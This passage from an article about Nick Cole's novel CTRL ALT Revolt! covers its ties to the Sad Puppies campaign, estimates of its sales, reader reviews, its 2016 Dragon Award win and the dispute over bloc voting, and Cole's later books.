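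The novelist Larry Correia started the other campaign, the Sad Puppies, in 2013 to get one of his own books nominated, and in later years it put forward whole lists of works. Its supporters said that Hugo voters rewarded political correctness. Opponents saw it as a right-wing campaign against diversity in the field, and many also objected to voting by list, because a fairly small group that votes together can fill most of a ballot.

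A Castalia edition therefore placed Cole on one side of a quarrel that science fiction fans already knew well. He had allies on that side before the hardback came out. Wright, a Castalia author, had told his readers to buy the book immediately, and Correia promoted it too. These connections probably affected who believed Cole's account of Harper Voyager, though they have no bearing on whether it was true.

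### How well did it sell?

There are no public sales figures. The most detailed estimate comes from a commenter at Mad Genius Club in mid-February 2016, when the book stood at about number 400 on Amazon. The commenter guessed that this rank meant around 200 sales and loans a day. The loans came through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that pays authors for each page a subscriber reads. At half a cent a page, a complete reading of this book would earn Cole $2.50 to $3.00, while a sale at 99 cents earned him about 35 cents. If half of the 200 were loans, his daily income would be:

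100 × $2.50 to $3.00 = $250 to $300 from loans

100 × $0.35 = $35 from sales

This comes to roughly $285 to $335 a day, assuming every borrower finished the book and the rank held. The whole estimate depends on the figure of 200, which is a guess.

Another commenter there reported that the novel was number one in cyberpunk, but that ranking may be less impressive than it sounds. Under File 770's *First Dragon Awards Presented* (2016), a commenter explained that self-publishing authors choose keywords that place their books in Amazon's subcategories. In some of the smaller subcategories, a handful of sales puts a book in the top 100. First place takes more sales, but nobody recorded how many.

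Some people also bought the book to make a point. Bradley bought it and another of Cole's novels to show support after reading the blog post. A Mad Genius Club commenter paid 99 cents for it as soon as the news arrived and looked forward to reading something "banned by major publisher" after finishing a few other books. A sceptic in the same discussion called the dispute a marketing "windfall" for Cole.

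Correia, who was on Cole's side, thought much the same about the publicity. He wrote on his blog, Monster Hunter Nation, that the book "probably had an attention edge" because its first publisher had dropped it for what he considered ridiculous political reasons. He had also given it a "Book Bomb", in which he asks his many readers to buy the same book on the same day. The horror writer Brian Niemeier writes in *2016*, his review of that year, that his own first novel reached number 418 on all of Amazon through a Book Bomb, the fourth biggest up to then. Cole's book had about the same rank in February. Correia's promotion, the dispute and the very low price could each account for a good part of that rank, and the surviving evidence does not show how much each contributed.

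On Goodreads, *CTRL ALT Revolt!* has 1,189 ratings, compared with 747 for *Soda Pop Soldier*. These figures don't suggest that Cole lost half his audience, as he says Harper Voyager had predicted. The price makes the comparison a little unfair, because the e-book of *Soda Pop Soldier* cost $8.99 at the time. Readers also liked the prequel less, rating it 3.81 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 for *Soda Pop Soldier*. Its average is the lowest of the ten books at the top of Cole's page. The controversy may well have brought in readers whom a book about gamers did not suit.

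### What reviewers liked and disliked

Almost every reviewer liked Mara. Sharps, whose review Desertcart also carries, thought her easily the best of the human characters. Bradley found her unusually believable and sympathetic, and was pleased that Cole had not filled her with "feminist propaganda". Muncie nearly gave up halfway through and thought most of the cast were "action figures with a pulse", but he called Mara the book's saving grace. His praise is the most telling because he disagreed with the book's right-wing politics, whereas Bradley had bought his copy to support the author and was writing for *Sci Phi Journal*, whose editor, Jason Rennie, belonged to the Sad Puppies' circle.

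They differed much more about SILAS. Sharps thought it "probably the best character of all", because the disagreements within the Consensus give it an inner conflict. His review never mentioned abortion. It said that SILAS turns against humanity after watching too much reality television, which Sharps enjoyed as a joke. Bradley said little about SILAS as a character and treated its motive only as a clever way to start the plot. Muncie was always eager to get back to the AI's scenes but found the character a little one-sided. Another reader on Desertcart thought SILAS's reasoning made a lot of sense, "unfortunately".

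A Mad Genius Club commenter who had not read the chapter asked why the machines would consider only abortion, and not also the execution of innocent people or the civilian deaths that armies accept in war. The commenter thought a good science fiction editor might have pushed Cole to work out the machines' morality more fully. This suggestion is reasonable, and following it would have made the premise stronger and less obviously partisan.

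Readers' opinions of the game scenes depended on how much they cared about games. The virtual action bored Muncie for the first half of the book because players lose so little when they die in a game. Sharps had the same problem with *Soda Pop Soldier*, but not with this book, because the robots were closing in on real people. A third reviewer, who loves cyberpunk, thought Cole wrote these scenes better than any other author had.

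Bradley enjoyed the political jokes most and quoted them at length. He suspected that Harper Voyager objected to them more than to the abortion chapter. The cyberpunk fan smiled at the libertarian opinions and kept reading, but took off a star for the ending, comparing the emotional effect of the epilogue to that of a weather report. Sharps also thought Cole had rushed parts of the plot. Another Desertcart reader loved the ending and was glad it left room for more.

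The Bookwyrm's 2018 review has few complaints. It calls the premise "completely plausible" in context, calls the editor "clueless", and cites the novel's Dragon Award as proof that Cole was right.

### The 2016 Dragon Award

Dragon Con, a large fan convention in Atlanta, introduced the Dragon Awards for its thirtieth anniversary. On 4 September 2016, *CTRL ALT Revolt!* won the prize for Best Apocalyptic Novel. (The Bookwyrm remembers it as the science fiction prize, which in fact went to Wright's *Somewhither*.) Locus' *2016 Dragon Awards Winners* (2016) lists five other finalists:

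- *Chasing Freedom* by Marina Fontaine
- *Dark Age* by Felix O. Hartmann
- *The Fifth Season* by N. K. Jemisin
- *The Desert and the Blade* by S. M. Stirling
- *A Time to Die* by Mark Wandrey

Jemisin's novel had won the Hugo for best novel two weeks earlier, so voters for the two awards had different tastes. Locus lists Castalia House as the publisher of Cole's book, although Castalia's hardback had been out for only six weeks and the self-published edition had been on sale since February.

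According to the convention's press release, *Dragon Awards Winners Announced* (Douglas, 2016), fans nominated works over several months, and the organisers drew the finalists from the most popular nominations. A second vote then decided the winners. Anyone could take part by registering an email address, without paying or attending the convention. Dragon Con's president, Pat Henry, said that too many other awards limited voting to members or "so-called experts".

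The press release contains no vote totals. A File 770 commenter complained of being banned from Mad Genius Club after pointing out that the numbers were missing, and others noted that the awards' website did not name the administrators. Without the totals, nobody outside Dragon Con can judge how much an organised group affected the result. Five hundred people voting together would be half of 1,000 voters but 2.5 percent of 20,000.

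### Did the Puppies decide it?

Women Write About Comics' *Winners Announced for Inaugural Dragon Awards* argues that the results reflected the Puppies' taste more than that of fans in general. Authors sympathetic to the Puppies, Cole among them, won four of the seven prizes for novels. During the voting, Beale published a list of his choices, which matched the winners in every novel category except young adult, where he picked a book by Dave Freer but Terry Pratchett won. Beale's own company published two of the winners on his list, Cole's and Wright's.

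Random guesses would match the winners in those six categories about once in 63,500 attempts, but Beale could have matched them by being good at spotting favourites. David Weber and Naomi Novik, who won two of the six, had large followings of their own. A File 770 commenter wondered whether Beale had backed Novik to support his claim to be a kingmaker.

The article's best example is the horror prize, which went to Niemeier's *Souldancer*, a book with only eight reviews on Amazon and three on Goodreads at the time. Niemeier has since confirmed much of this, saying that he campaigned for the award to avenge his fans after Hugo voters snubbed him, and that he gave the book away shortly before voting closed. The rules allowed authors to campaign, so he did nothing wrong, but the result is better evidence of his ability to mobilise people than of which horror novel readers loved most that year.

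Readers argued about this under the article. One, called Michael, denied that the awards had been obscure, saying that Dragon Con had advertised them repeatedly to its 142,000 Facebook followers and that well-known authors outside the Puppies had discussed them. Two other commenters thought that hardly anyone at the convention had heard of the awards. Another reader mocked the article as a conspiracy theory from people who had not got their way. Doris V. Sutherland, who defended the article, replied that she did not mean a conspiracy, but had the impression that few people had voted and that too many of the voters came from the same niche.

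Low turnout is the most convincing explanation, though it is unproven without the vote totals. It holds even if Puppy supporters did not follow orders, and there are signs that they did not. Correia voted for losing candidates in alternate history, film and television. In Cole's category, he considered three of the finalists friends, refused to say which he had chosen, and used his victory post to recommend Wandrey's novel.

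Cole's win is also easier to explain than Niemeier's. The article gives examples of campaigning by Correia, Wright and Niemeier but none by Cole. Cole had already written a best-selling novel, and his new book had been in the news. Still, that news had spread fastest among people who shared his view of publishers, many of whom also took an interest in the new awards. The prize shows that the book had enthusiastic readers who voted, but it cannot support The Bookwyrm's conclusion about the editor, because some of their enthusiasm came from the dispute.

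### Cole's later work

Cole stayed close to this circle for a while. In January 2017, he was a contributor to *Forbidden Thoughts*, an anthology with a foreword by the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 1/5/17 But You Scroll One Lousy Pixel* (2017) quotes another contributor, L. Jagi Lamplighter, who traces the book to an email exchange among the Sad Puppies. Rennie had proposed a collection of "anti-PC stories" modelled on *Dangerous Visions*, Harlan Ellison's 1967 anthology of taboo-breaking science fiction. Wright, Niemeier and Brad Torgersen also wrote stories for it, and Correia supplied some of his original Sad Puppies posts.

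His biggest success was the military science fiction series *Galaxy's Edge*. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nick Cole* page lists two more Dragon Award nominations, both for books in that series. *Order of the Centurion* lost, and *Savage Wars* won the 2020 prize for military science fiction or fantasy. Cole also returned to the world of *Soda Pop Soldier* with *Pop Kult Warlord*, and in 2021 he began another series with *Strange Company*. His books now have more than 81,000 ratings on Goodreads, and *CTRL ALT Revolt!* accounts for about 1.5 percent of them.
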